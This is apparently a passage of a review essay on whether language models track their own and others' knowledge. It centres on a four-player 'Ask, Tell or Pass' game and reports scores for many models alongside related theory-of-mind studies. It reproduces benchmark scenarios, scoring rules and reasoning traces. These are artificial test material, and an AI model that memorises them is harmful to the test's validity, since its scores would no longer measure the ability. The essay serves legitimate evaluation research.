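An earlier study found that children showed more awareness of their ignorance in their actions than in their answers. Kim, Paulus and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children's Sensitivity to Their Own Ignorance in Informing Others*, asked 36 three- and four-year-olds whether they wanted to tell a man named Max what was in a box or leave it to the experimenter. They chose to tell him on 63% of trials when they had seen which toy went in, 47% when they had seen two possible toys, and 33% when they had seen none. When the experimenter later asked them directly whether they knew what was in the box, they tended to overclaim in the two-toy condition.

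These choices are a rough measure, since the children declined to help Max on more than a third of the trials where they knew the answer and agreed on a third of those where they had no idea. But a subject that fails to report its ignorance may still take it into account when choosing what to do, so an experimenter should look at both reports and choices.

### Why partial exposure is not an out-of-date belief

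None of these children had to stop claiming knowledge that they once had. In a partial exposure task, a child never sees which toy goes into the box. Someone who saw the apple before leaving the room has to recognise that what they saw may no longer be true. A child could learn the rule "if I didn't see it go in, I don't know", pass Rohwer and colleagues' task, and still be certain about the apple after leaving the room.

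If young children mistake an easy answer for knowledge, an out-of-date belief should be even harder for them to recognize, because only one answer comes to mind and it was once correct. Rohwer and colleagues also cite research by Marjorie Taylor and colleagues on children who had just learned new facts about animals, such as that a tiger's stripes provide camouflage. Minutes later, 86% of four-year-olds and 57% of five-year-olds said they had known the facts for a long time. These children had gained knowledge rather than lost it, but they too failed to notice a change in their own epistemic state.

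Helming and colleagues came closer to the apple scenario by testing whether children would doubt a belief they already held. A child looked into two boxes, one with a toy dog and one with a toy fox, and pointed to the one with the dog. A puppet then looked and either agreed or disagreed. Both three- and five-year-olds looked again more often after a disagreement, and they were then more likely to start with the box the puppet had chosen. The three-year-olds did this even though they failed the standard false-belief questions.

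This suggests that three-year-olds can treat a current belief as possibly wrong and know how to check it. But only 23 of the 71 children compared looked again more often after the puppet disagreed with them than after it agreed, while 10 did the opposite and 38 showed no difference. The puppet also gave the children a reason to doubt themselves, and nobody provides one in the apple scenario. And the toys had not moved, so the children were checking whether they had made a mistake rather than whether their information was out of date.

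### Adults who credit others with too much

Adults also make errors about who knows what. Bio and Khemlani, in *Naïve epistemics* (2026), gave people puzzles about a scavenger hunt. In one, Taylor is in the study, the library is locked, and Taylor knows that if there is a globe in the library, the password is "pear". There is a globe in the library, so readers can conclude that the password is "pear". Taylor cannot see the globe and therefore cannot work this out. Many people still answered that Taylor knows the password, a mistake Bio and Khemlani call an "omniscience error".

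People built their answers by clicking on words and phrases. In the first three experiments, they made omniscience errors on 39% to 50% of puzzles. Even when told outright that the character did not know about the object in the other room, they made the error on 27% of puzzles in one experiment and 17% in another. The available phrases included "knows" and "believes", which may have encouraged them to talk about the character's mind. When people typed their answers freely, the rate fell to 13%.

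Bio and Khemlani explain the errors by proposing that people first build a mental picture of a situation and then attach a tag saying who knows about it. If they update the picture but not the tag, the character seems to know everything in it. As Goldman's theory predicts, these errors involve attributing one's own knowledge to someone else. A missing tag could also explain overconfidence about the apple, if people lose track of when they last looked, a problem that Pollock's time stamps prevented in OSCAR. This second explanation is a conjecture that Bio and Khemlani did not test.

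### Who "I" refers to in the KaBLE benchmark

A well-known result about language models is easy to mistake for evidence about self-modelling. In *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions about knowledge and belief, and reported that all of them had trouble acknowledging "first-person" false beliefs. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% on true first-person beliefs to 64.4% on false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models did much better with false beliefs in the third person. The newer models averaged 95% on third-person false beliefs and 62.6% on first-person ones, while the older models averaged 79% and 52.5%.

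The "I" in these questions is the user, not the model, so this gap differs from the one between self and other in Ackerman's game, though the two look similar. The questions have the form "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where p is false. The right answer is yes, because the user has just said so. A model that replies that p is false has confused what the user believes with what is true. The third-person questions are the same except that they name somebody, such as James, instead of using "I", so the comparison is between two people other than the model, one of whom is talking to it.

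KaBLE's first-person questions therefore belong in the top row of the earlier table, with Sally. They do not require the model to check whether its own information is still current. A model could fail them because it learned in training to correct users' mistakes, yet still allow for the possibility that someone might have moved the apple. It could also answer them all correctly and go on claiming to know what is in the box.

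## The Ask, Tell or Pass experiment: design and results

KaBLE, like most tests of theory of mind in language models, requires the model to state what somebody believes. Ackerman instead put the model into a game and recorded what it did. The idea comes from experiments on infants and apes, who cannot answer questions about beliefs, so psychologists infer what they understand from how they act. Language models answer such questions so fluently that a correct answer is weak evidence of how they arrived at it.

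### Early success on false-belief stories

Michal Kosinski reported in 2023 that language models could solve false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones for the version published in 2024. In that version, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, as Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) report in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*.

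James Strachan and colleagues then compared two families of models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. GPT-4 matched or beat people at recognising false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, but struggled with faux pas, in which someone says something awkward without realising it. LLaMA2, an openly available model, beat people on faux pas. Follow-up tests suggested that it may have been biased towards answering that people didn't know something, and that it had no special insight. A model with that bias would get a perfect score on a test in which ignorance is always the right answer.

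*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023), the best-known challenge to these results, altered Kosinski's stories. In one original story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly continued "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", giving it a probability of 99%. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the probability of "chocolate" was still 95%. It was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself.

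Another of Ullman's variations asked about a different character. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, then Mark moves it to a box and leaves too. Asked where Mark thinks the cat is when both return, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 99%, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Stories of this kind usually end with someone looking in the wrong place, and GPT-3.5 seems to have followed that pattern.

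Ullman thinks a few failures like these should count for more than dozens of successes. He compares the model to a machine that gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would give the machine 99% for multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorised answers and never learned the method. In a reply partly quoted in *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), Kosinski pointed out that Ullman had altered two of the forty tasks. That is a small sample, but a few clear failures are enough for Ullman's argument.

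The failures may not have been failures of theory of mind. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag story one step at a time and concluded that models often miss the common-sense point that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model that misses this could reason well about beliefs and still give the wrong answer about what Sam believes.

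Rewording a problem causes less trouble for newer models, but an unfamiliar structure still lowers their accuracy. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) used logic puzzles in which each of ten people must work out a fact about themselves, such as whether their forehead is muddy, from what they see and what the others say. Most of the models analysed solved the standard puzzle even when it was reworded to be about gymnasts waiting to hear who had reached a final. Accuracy fell sharply when each person could see only a random selection of the others, although the same logical procedure solves both versions.

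### Describing a mind and acting on the description

People who can predict what someone will do usually act on the prediction. Matthew Riemer and colleagues argue in *Can Large Language Models Adapt to Other Agents In-Context?* (2024) that researchers cannot assume the same of language models. They distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, which also requires acting on the prediction. A player who correctly predicts that an opponent will choose rock every time, but keeps playing scissors, has only literal theory of mind.

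*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Overmark and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between "spectatorial" and "planning" theory of mind. In its game, MindGames, a player has to find out what somebody believes and wants and then persuade them to act differently. People did 11% better than o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. But o1-preview did better than people when players were given the other person's preferences at the start. Moore and colleagues suggest that people know to ask what others want because they have an implicit model of how wants lead to actions.

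*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between the two abilities even in purely verbal tests. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what a character would do also often disagreed with its own account of what the character thought.

MindGames tests many skills at once, including conversation and persuasion, so a poor score could have many causes. Ackerman wanted a task that also required action but tested as little as possible besides the ability to track who knows what.

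### The rules

The game has four players. The model is always player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. They start in a room with several containers, typically a bag, a box and a basket, each of which can hold one object. Nobody can see inside a closed container, but everyone in the room knows what happens in the room. Players outside learn only who enters or leaves. The rules state that if someone puts an object in a container while a player is outside, the narrator will not describe it to that player.

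The narrator tells a short story about people and objects moving around, then announces a question, such as "I am going to ask you what is in the box." Before anyone answers, the model may take one action.

- *Ask* any player what is in one container. This costs the model's team half a point.
- *Tell* any player what is in one container. This also costs half a point.
- *Pass*, which costs nothing.

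The named player then answers, and a correct answer earns that player's team one point. Asking and telling are private, and players may lie. Under the rules, the first team to four points wins, but the models never play that far. Ackerman presented each scenario separately, with the full rules, so a model could not learn from earlier rounds.

### The four tasks

Each task pairs scenarios in which the model should act with scenarios in which it should pass. The table gives a shortened example of each.

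| Task | The model should pass | The model should act |
|---|---|---|
| Self-knowledge | C puts a ball in the bag. D leaves. The narrator will ask you what is in the bag. | C puts an apple in the box. You leave. The narrator will ask you what is in the box. *Ask B.* |
| Teammate knowledge | B puts an apple in the bag. D leaves. The narrator will ask B what is in the bag. | B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. The narrator will ask B what is in the bag. *Tell B it is a ball.* |
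| True or false belief | C puts an orange in the bag. B leaves, then C leaves. The narrator will ask B what is in the bag. | C puts a ball in the box. B leaves. C moves the ball to the bag and puts a banana in the box. The narrator will ask B what is in the box. *Tell B it is a banana.* |
| Teammate or opponent | D puts a ball in the bag. C leaves. B moves the ball to the box and D puts an orange in the bag. The narrator will ask C what is in the bag. | B, rather than C, has missed the swap, and the narrator will ask B. *Tell B it is an orange.* |

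In the first version of the self-knowledge task, the player has stayed in the room, so asking would waste half a point. In the second, the player has left while others are still inside. B always knows the answer in this second version, and Ackerman counts *Ask B* as the only correct action.

The teammate-knowledge task reverses the roles. The model has stayed and knows what is in the bag, and it must work out whether B knows too. The true-or-false-belief task is harder, because B has left in both versions. The model has to work out whether the contents still match what B last saw, and in some scenarios somebody changes them and then changes them back. The last task tests whether the model knows which team each person is on. Telling C about the orange would give the other team a point, so the model should pass, although Ackerman also accepts a lie.

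The self-knowledge and teammate-knowledge tasks, which Ackerman describes as parallel, differ both in whose knowledge is in question and in whether the story reports a change. When the teammate needs to be told something, the model has seen D swap the apple for a ball, but when the model itself needs to ask, the narrator has mentioned no change. This second difference matters for interpreting the results. The experiment has no task in which the model has also left and cannot tell whether B still knows what is in a box, which would separate the two differences.

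### The models, the people and the search for copies

Ackerman tested 28 models that seven providers had released since May 2024, running the reasoning models with reasoning both on and off where possible. In the runs without written reasoning, which covered 22 models, a model had to reply with only its action. The first token of an action such as "Ask(B, Box)" determines whether the model will ask, tell or pass, so the model has to make that choice in a single forward pass.

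There were 26 scenarios, each a different combination of who knew, believed or had missed what, and who would have to answer. Each model saw every scenario ten times with different objects and containers, making 260 trials. Ackerman generated these in advance and used the same ones for all the models. The scoring gives the two halves of each task equal weight, so a model that always passes gets 50%, as does one that always takes the other plausible action. A model with a bias like LLaMA2's can therefore score no better than chance. A model can score below 50% by choosing an action that is wrong in both versions, such as telling C about the apple when the narrator is going to question the model itself.

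Ten people also played each scenario once. Ackerman recruited them through Slack channels about AI alignment and paid them $30 an hour. He acknowledges that they were probably more attentive and better at following complicated rules than most people, and uses their results only to show that the scenarios are clear and that people can do the tasks. They did well on all four tasks, and their performance did not drop on self-knowledge.

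To check whether the models might have seen something like the game in training, Ackerman searched four open collections of training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens, for twelve distinctive phrases from the prompts. Six of them, including "Inside the room are an empty", did not occur at all. The most common, "In the action phase", occurred 371 times in the largest collection, compared with 192,211 times for the ordinary phrase "leaves the room". This is good evidence that the wording is new, at least in those collections, though most of the models' developers do not publish their training data. It is weaker evidence that the situation is new, because false-belief tasks also consist of stories in which people leave rooms and others move things.

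### Results without written reasoning

The 22 models averaged about 52% on the self-knowledge task (95% confidence interval 47% to 57%), about what guessing would give. On teammate knowledge they averaged 68%, and the best models did as well as people. Newer models tended to do better on the three tasks about other players, and a model that did well on one of those usually did well on the others. Self-knowledge scores, however, did not rise with release date or general ability, and they did not correlate with performance on any other task.

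Averages hide a good deal of variation between models. Ackerman gives separate scores for seven of the more capable models and for the seven weakest that were still available at the time of the follow-up tests.

| Percentage correct without written reasoning | Self-knowledge | Teammate knowledge | True or false belief | Teammate or opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50 | 98 | 98 | 78 |
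| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 98 | 60 | 54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 87 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 77 | 53 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 92 | 57 | 48 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 90 | 63 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60 | 83 | 58 | 54 |
| Seven weakest models (average) | 39 | 44 | 43 | 48 |

Five of the models scored exactly 50% on self-knowledge. A model that takes the same action in every trial gets this score automatically, whereas five models that guessed would be unlikely to all get exactly half the trials right. In the one self-knowledge trial that Ackerman prints in full, with the apple in the box, GPT-5 passed. A model that always passes acts as if it knows the answer, whether or not it has left the room.

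The scores also qualify the claim that recent models track what others know. Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfect on teammate knowledge but got only 60% on true or false belief, and most of the other models have a similar gap. A model would produce this pattern if it told its teammate the answer whenever they were outside the room and otherwise passed. This rule always gives the right answer on the teammate-knowledge task, because B is inside whenever the model should pass and outside whenever it should tell. It scores 50% on true or false belief, where B is always outside. Claude Opus 4.6 does behave this way in a scenario that Ackerman prints, where it tells B about an orange that B saw go into the bag and that nobody has touched since. Of the seven models, only GPT-5.2-chat clearly distinguished absent teammates who were wrong from those who were right.

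This makes the failure on self-knowledge more puzzling, because the same rule would have solved that task too. A model only needs to notice that it is outside while others are inside, and then ask. If Claude Opus 4.6 relied on who had left the room when it dealt with B, it had the same cue about itself and did not use it. The difference between reported and unreported changes is a less convincing explanation for that model, since it apparently did not need a reported change to conclude that B should be told something. The explanation fits GPT-5.2-chat better, because that model seems to have tracked what happened to the contents after B left, and the self-knowledge task reported no changes to track.

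### An inconsistency about older models

The scores in the table contradict Ackerman's claim that models older than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, did no better than chance on any of the tasks without written reasoning. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 90% on teammate knowledge. With about 60 trials in that task, luck is not a plausible explanation. Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, scored 77%.

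The claim is closer to the truth for the true-or-false-belief task, where GPT-4o scored 63% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 53%. Newer models don't always succeed, either. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 83% on teammate knowledge, but its successor, V3.2, was among the weakest models at 48%. The general upward trend may well be real, but mid-2025 does not cleanly separate models that can track a teammate's knowledge from those that cannot.

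None of this affects Ackerman's main finding that no model scored notably above chance on the self-knowledge task. GPT-4o scored highest of the seven capable models, at 62.5%.

### Results with written reasoning

Models did better when they could write out their reasoning before acting. Even older models did well on the tasks about other players, and the best models were nearly perfect on all four tasks. Several recent models reached human level on self-knowledge, where scores now rose with release date and general ability. GPT-5, which had passed in the apple scenario when it had to act at once, asked B when it could reason first. But DeepSeek-R1, an earlier reasoning model, was inconsistent, asking its teammate in one self-knowledge scenario and passing in two others that were nearly identical.

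Among the models that Ackerman tested both with and without reasoning, the largest benefit of reasoning was that they stopped telling people things unnecessarily. Without it, models tended to give the answer to whoever was going to need it, even an opponent or a teammate who already had it right. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about the orange when it acted immediately, but passed after writing out that B had seen the orange go in. Models that could reason also lied more, and more shrewdly, giving up half a point to mislead an opponent who would otherwise have answered correctly.

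Reasoning models do not have an advantage on every test of this kind. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* adapts two classic cognitive science experiments to an interactive game and finds that leading reasoning models do significantly worse on them than older models. Because this result compares different models, it is weaker evidence about the effect of reasoning than Ackerman's comparison of the same model with and without reasoning.

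### More events, or more changes in who knows what

A model might do well on the tasks about other players by using superficial features of the story, without working out what anybody knows. Ackerman tested for this by making the scenarios harder in two ways.

The first was to add events that didn't affect what the model had to track. The second was to add changes in somebody's epistemic state while keeping the number of events the same. For example, B leaves, someone moves an object so that B's belief about its location becomes false, and someone then moves it back so that the belief is true again. If models were failing only because the stories were long, extra events of any kind should have hurt their performance.

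When models answered without written reasoning, irrelevant events had small and inconsistent effects on accuracy, but certain kinds of extra epistemic change lowered it. Ackerman takes this as a sign that the successful models track who knows what, using something like a limited working memory. The extra scenarios also served as a check on the main results, since they covered the same 26 combinations of knowledge and belief with different sequences of events. Average accuracy on teammate knowledge was 68% in the original scenarios, 70% with irrelevant events added, and 67% in the comparison set with few epistemic changes.

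The working-memory interpretation is plausible, but a simpler one is that the model has more changes to track, whether or not it tracks B's belief. In the example above, every change in B's belief is also a change in what the container holds. Models that answer without written steps also lose accuracy as changes accumulate in tasks that have nothing to do with beliefs. The load experiment is therefore good evidence that models respond to the events that matter, and somewhat weaker evidence that they represent B's belief itself.

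Models with written reasoning were also sensitive to extra epistemic changes. Irrelevant events hurt their performance too, apparently because a longer story gave them more chances to become confused as they reasoned. But neither kind of load affected their performance on the self-knowledge task. Ackerman takes this as suggestive evidence that they were not solving it by tracking their own epistemic state through the story. They would not have needed to, because whether the player should ask depends on where everyone is at the end, and a model that checks this once can ignore most of what came before.

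### Models released since the study

The newest model series in the study are Anthropic's Claude 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1. The strongest public models at the end of 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4) have not been tested on the game. The results come from one researcher and one game, and no other group has published a replication. Ackerman calls them preliminary and recommends trying different games and newer models. He does not claim that language models are inherently unable to represent their own knowledge without writing first.

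Other groups have tested related abilities. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) also moves away from passive questions, and studies whether models can bring about beliefs in others by planning and acting. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) has pairs of players try to settle on the same choice. In its most demanding condition, neither player has been told who the other is, and both know this, so each has to set aside its own identity and reason from their shared ignorance. But that ignorance is present from the start and stated in the prompt, whereas in Ask, Tell or Pass a player who has left the room has to discover that they are missing something.

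Gabay and colleagues question the model only in the round when it has just received enough information to work out its own status. The right answer is therefore always yes or no, and a model that never admitted ignorance would not be penalised. Their puzzles still look closer to the self-knowledge task, because the model plays one of the ten people and may answer "I don't know".

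## Why models fail the self-knowledge task without written reasoning

When it had to act immediately, Claude Opus 4.6 told its teammate what was in the bag if the teammate had left the room, but did nothing if Claude itself had left. Ackerman attributes failures like this to models' difficulty seeing themselves as players subject to the same rules as everyone else. At least four other explanations are possible, and they don't all fit the same models. For several of the best models, the evidence rules out the most charitable explanation, that they were playing well, but it does not yet show that the difficulty is specific to the self.

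### Passing may be the better bet

To maximise the expected score, a player should ask about the apple only if a change is more likely than not. Asking an honest B guarantees the right answer and so scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Passing and answering "an apple" scores p points on average, where p is the probability that nothing has changed.

The rules don't specify how often players move things. If each of the three people in the room has a 20% chance of having taken the apple, p is 0.8³, or about 0.51, and passing is slightly better than asking. If the chance is 25% each, p falls to 0.42 and asking is better. But if B answers correctly only 90% of the time, the value of asking drops to 0.4. A model that passes may therefore understand that it no longer knows what is in the box. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily. If asking had deducted only a tenth of a point, it would have been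 better than passing whenever p was below 0.9, and a pass would have been much harder to justify.

The ten human players usually asked, which shows that they understood the task as intended but not that passing is a mistake. The models' other choices are better evidence on that question. Claude Opus 4.6 gave up half a point to tell B about an orange that B had seen go into the bag, which a model that was passing to save points would be unlikely to do.

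Ackerman also ran two control experiments. In the first, the stories stayed the same, but instead of choosing an action, the model answered a yes-or-no question with no points at stake: "Do you know for certain what the box currently contains?" Six capable models averaged 61.5% correct, with a confidence interval (49% to 74%) that includes chance. They averaged 95.0% on the same question about B, and 99.7% when asked what B believed was in a container whose contents had changed while B was away.

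The second control kept the original actions and payoffs but replaced the story with a list of who knew what. A player who had stayed in the room read that they knew what the box currently contained. A player who had left read what the box contained when they left, followed by "Things can happen while you are out of the room." Six of seven models now chose correctly every time.

| Percentage correct on self-knowledge | Action, from the story | Yes-or-no question, from the story | Action, from the list |
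|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-chat | 50 | 52.5 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 52.5 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | excluded (did not keep to one word) | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 77.5 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 62.5 | 100 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 60 | 74.2 | 43.3 |

GPT-5.2-chat, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored at or near chance even on the yes-or-no question, where claiming to know saved nothing. A score near 50% doesn't show whether a model kept answering "yes" or kept answering "no", but either way its answers did not depend on whether it had left the room. The incentive to save therefore cannot fully explain these three models' failures.

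Gemini 3 Flash is a different case because it usually answered correctly about its own knowledge but scored 50% when it had to act. It may have represented its uncertainty correctly and still guessed because it rated the apple as probably there. The second control counts against this explanation, because Gemini asked every time when it worked from the list, even though asking still carried a half-point penalty.

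But the list may have prompted that answer. The sentence about things happening while you are out could lead the model to take a change seriously, and perhaps to judge one more likely. The two kinds of entry also begin differently ("You know" and "When you left"), so a model could choose the right action from the wording without inferring anything about its own position. Rerunning the control without the extra sentence would show how much of the improvement that sentence caused.

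The results with the list show that six of the models understood the rules and could find the right action once they were told who knew what. They do not show this for DeepSeek V3.1, whose self-knowledge score fell from 60.0% to 43.3% when it was given the list, even though its scores on the other three tasks rose.

Ackerman repeated the second control, which gives the model a list, with seven of the weakest models, and their average on self-knowledge rose only from 39% to 49%. Kimi K2 was the only one that improved by a wide margin on every task, going from 53% to 81% on self-knowledge. DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 30% to 3% on self-knowledge, and Qwen3-Next-80B fell to 3% on teammate knowledge and to zero on true or false belief. Ackerman suspects that some models mistook the list for an answer key. All seven answered a simple comprehension question correctly on at least 175 of 180 trials,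 so they could read the list, but most could not use it to choose a good move. Their failures in the original game are therefore poor evidence of a self-modelling deficit, and the case for one rests on the six models that used the list correctly.

### Reading the story as a complete record

Closed-world reasoning, which assumes that anything the narrator doesn't mention didn't happen, is safe in most stories but not for the objects in this game. If the narrator doesn't mention the box, a model that reasons this way will treat that as evidence that the box is untouched.

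Ackerman prints three reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 in nearly identical situations. Someone puts an object in a container, the player leaves, and the others stay.

In the successful trace, DeepSeek-R1 first reasons that the box must still hold the stapler, since the story mentions nothing else. It then notes that a player outside the room would not hear about a change, works out that B and C are still inside, and asks B.

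In the second trace, the object is a brick in a basket. DeepSeek-R1 repeats the rule about undescribed changes and correctly infers that it wouldn't know if something had happened. But it then notes that the story mentions no arrivals, departures or actions, and concludes that "we must assume that the state remains as you last saw it". Near the end it adds, "The scenario is what happened." It confuses what the narrator told the player with what took place in the room, and it passes.

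In the third trace, DeepSeek-R1 writes several times that it cannot be certain. It correctly compares the payoffs, which are one point for passing if the brick is still in the bag and half a point for asking, and considers which outcome is more likely. Its only evidence is that the story doesn't report a change, which it takes as a reason to think there wasn't one, so it passes. The payoff comparison depends on p, and DeepSeek-R1 estimated p by assuming that the story reports every change.

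In all three traces, DeepSeek-R1 completes the first three steps of revising a belief. It recalls what it saw, notes that it has left, and notes that someone could have moved the object. In the two unsuccessful traces, it fails at the fourth step, where "I know" should become "I last saw", because it raises the right doubt and then dismisses it.

GPT-5 avoided this error in the apple scenario when it could reason first. It wrote that the narrator might leave out events in the room but would still report anyone coming or going.

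These traces show that models sometimes read the story as a complete record. They don't show that Claude Opus 4.6 passes for this reason when it has to act immediately, because they come from a different model that was reasoning in writing, and a written trace may not match the computation behind the choice. The control with the list fits this explanation, since the added sentence contradicts a complete-record reading, but it fits several of the other explanations equally well.

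### Not seeing oneself as a player

A model might process "You leave the room" as a statement about a character in a story it is reading from the outside, without concluding that it can no longer see the box itself. Ackerman prefers this explanation, and the pronouns in the reasoning traces offer some support for it. Models that referred to the player as "you" tended to do worse on the self-knowledge task than models that wrote "I".

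The pattern does not always hold. In traces that used "I" very heavily, the model tended to keep insisting that it knew the answer. The model fails in the trace about the brick in the basket, which uses "you", as expected, but it also fails in the trace about the brick in the bag, which uses "I". It is also unclear whether writing "I" helps, because a model that has already worked out its own position may be more likely to write "I". An experimenter could test this by telling the same model to reason in the first person on some trials and in the second person on others. Even that test would provide little evidence about models that write nothing before they act.

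Other experiments suggest that models have no general trouble with being made a character in a story. *EgoSocialArena* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2024) rewrote an existing set of false-belief stories so that "you" replaced one of the characters. All eight models tested did better on the rewritten versions, by 4.8 to 15.6 percentage points, while people scored 97.4% on both. Part of the gain may come from easier questions. In one example, "Where does Bob think that Alice will look for the celery?" becomes "Where do you think that Alice will look for the celery?", which removes a layer of belief. The questions also concern what other characters believe, so a model could answer them without doubting its own information.

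A more basic form of the difficulty would be failing to work out which character one is. *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023) examines a proposal that a self, computationally, is a representation of one's body at a particular time and place, recognized as one's own. *Evaluating Self-Orienting in Language and Reasoning Models* bases a test on a related idea. A model has to reach a goal in a grid world without knowing which figure it controls, so it must identify itself before it can navigate. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 did this almost optimally, but the reasoning model o4-mini did not.

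GPT-4o could find itself in a grid, but it scored only 62.5% on the self-knowledge task, even though the prompt identified it as player A. Knowing which player you are is evidently not enough to work out what that player has missed. The o4-mini result suggests that reasoning does not always help with problems about the self, though comparing different models cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

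In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, models more often had trouble modelling the other player than themselves. Two models try to choose the same word from a list of four, and each has a profession that makes one of the words stand out. In one condition, the first player knows both professions and the second knows only their own. The first player should choose the word that fits the second player's profession, because the second player cannot guess the first player's. Most failures came from first players who did not allow for this ignorance. The prompts stated exactly who knew what, so if models do have a special problem modelling themselves, it seems to arise when they have to infer their own ignorance rather than when they are told about it.

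### Two tasks that differ in more than whose knowledge is in question

Neither the controls nor the yes-or-no questions remove a mismatch between the self-knowledge and teammate-knowledge tasks. The narrator reports the change that B has missed but never one that the player has missed. A model asked whether B knows what is in the bag can answer "no" because the narrator has just reported that D swapped the apple for a ball, but it has no such sentence to use when the question is about itself. Part of the gap between 95.0% and 61.5% could therefore be due to whether the change was reported.

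A fairer test would use one story for both questions. Suppose C puts an apple in the box while you, B, D and a third teammate, E, watch. You and E then leave together, and the others stay. The narrator wants to know what is in the box, and you must choose who answers for your team. In one version you choose between yourself and B, and in the other between E and B. In both versions, B is the better choice, neither choice carries a penalty, and the narrator reports no change. In half the stories, B would leave instead while you and E stayed, so that a model could not succeed by always choosing B.

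| When B has stayed: prefers B to itself? | When B has stayed: prefers B to E? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The model doubts other people's old information but not its own |
| No | No | The model overlooks unreported changes, whoever has missed them |
| Yes | Yes | The model allows for unseen change, and its failure in the original game came from the payoffs or the format |
| Yes | No | The model has more trouble with others than with itself |

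Only the first outcome would be evidence of a deficit specific to the self. Results may well differ between models. Claude Opus 4.6 seems to treat B's absence as a reason for doubt even when nobody has touched the bag, so it might doubt E and still trust itself. GPT-5.2-chat apparently tracks what happens to the contents, so it might doubt neither when no change is reported.

An experimenter could also add a reported event to the self-knowledge task. For example, the player might leave and then hear from the corridor that D has opened the box. The player still wouldn't know what the box contains, but the story would now state a reason for doubt. If models that normally pass began to ask, their original difficulty was probably with changes that nobody mentions.

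### Having the facts but not applying them

A model may also have all the information it needs and fail to use it when choosing what to do. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests for this with short stories in which somebody doesn't know a fact, such as that a grocery item has a hidden defect. Models have to identify the person's mental state, predict what the person will do, and judge whether the person's behaviour was reasonable. Leading models at the time did much better at the first task than at the other two.

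Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found an extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B, a small, openly available model. On the same stories, it recognised the characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. They considered two explanations: the model might lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a mental state to an action, or it might have the relevant knowledge but use it unreliably.

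A reminder of the character's mental state raised the behaviour score to 63.2%, which favours the second explanation for at least some of the errors. Saxena and colleagues caution that this improvement does not prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed. Reminders and other aids also had uneven effects. Adding answered examples to the prompt raised the model's behaviour prediction score to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging whether behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

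Stating the mental states is not always enough either. Saxena and colleagues gave three models annotated tables of those states on a harder benchmark about how mental states change from scene to scene, and the models still scored only 42.2%, 22.0% and 14.5%. This resembles the result for Ackerman's weakest models, which gained little from the list. All three of Saxena's models were small by current standards, so their scores may be weak evidence about models like GPT-5.2-chat.

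If models failed the self-knowledge task mainly because they did not apply what they know, they should answer the yes-or-no question correctly and then choose the wrong action. The seven weakest models do roughly that, averaging 73.8% on the question and 39.3% on the action. Gemini 3 Flash shows the same pattern, and DeepSeek V3.1 shows a milder version. But GPT-5.2-chat, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 do no better on the question than on the action. They seem to go wrong earlier, because they have read that they left the room but do not conclude that they may no longer know what is in it. None of the five explanations accounts for why the weakest models beat the more capable ones on the question about themselves.

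Two prompting methods suggest what might help a model reach that conclusion. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, which has a model first cut a story down to the events a character knows about and then answer from the shortened version. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) instead recommend keeping the whole story and writing out what the character does not know. They first put a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" before every event a character had missed, and the models' accuracy on false-belief questions rose substantially. They then had models work out for themselves what the character did and did not know before answering. This second method beat existing prompting methods by an average of 7.3% on false-belief questions.

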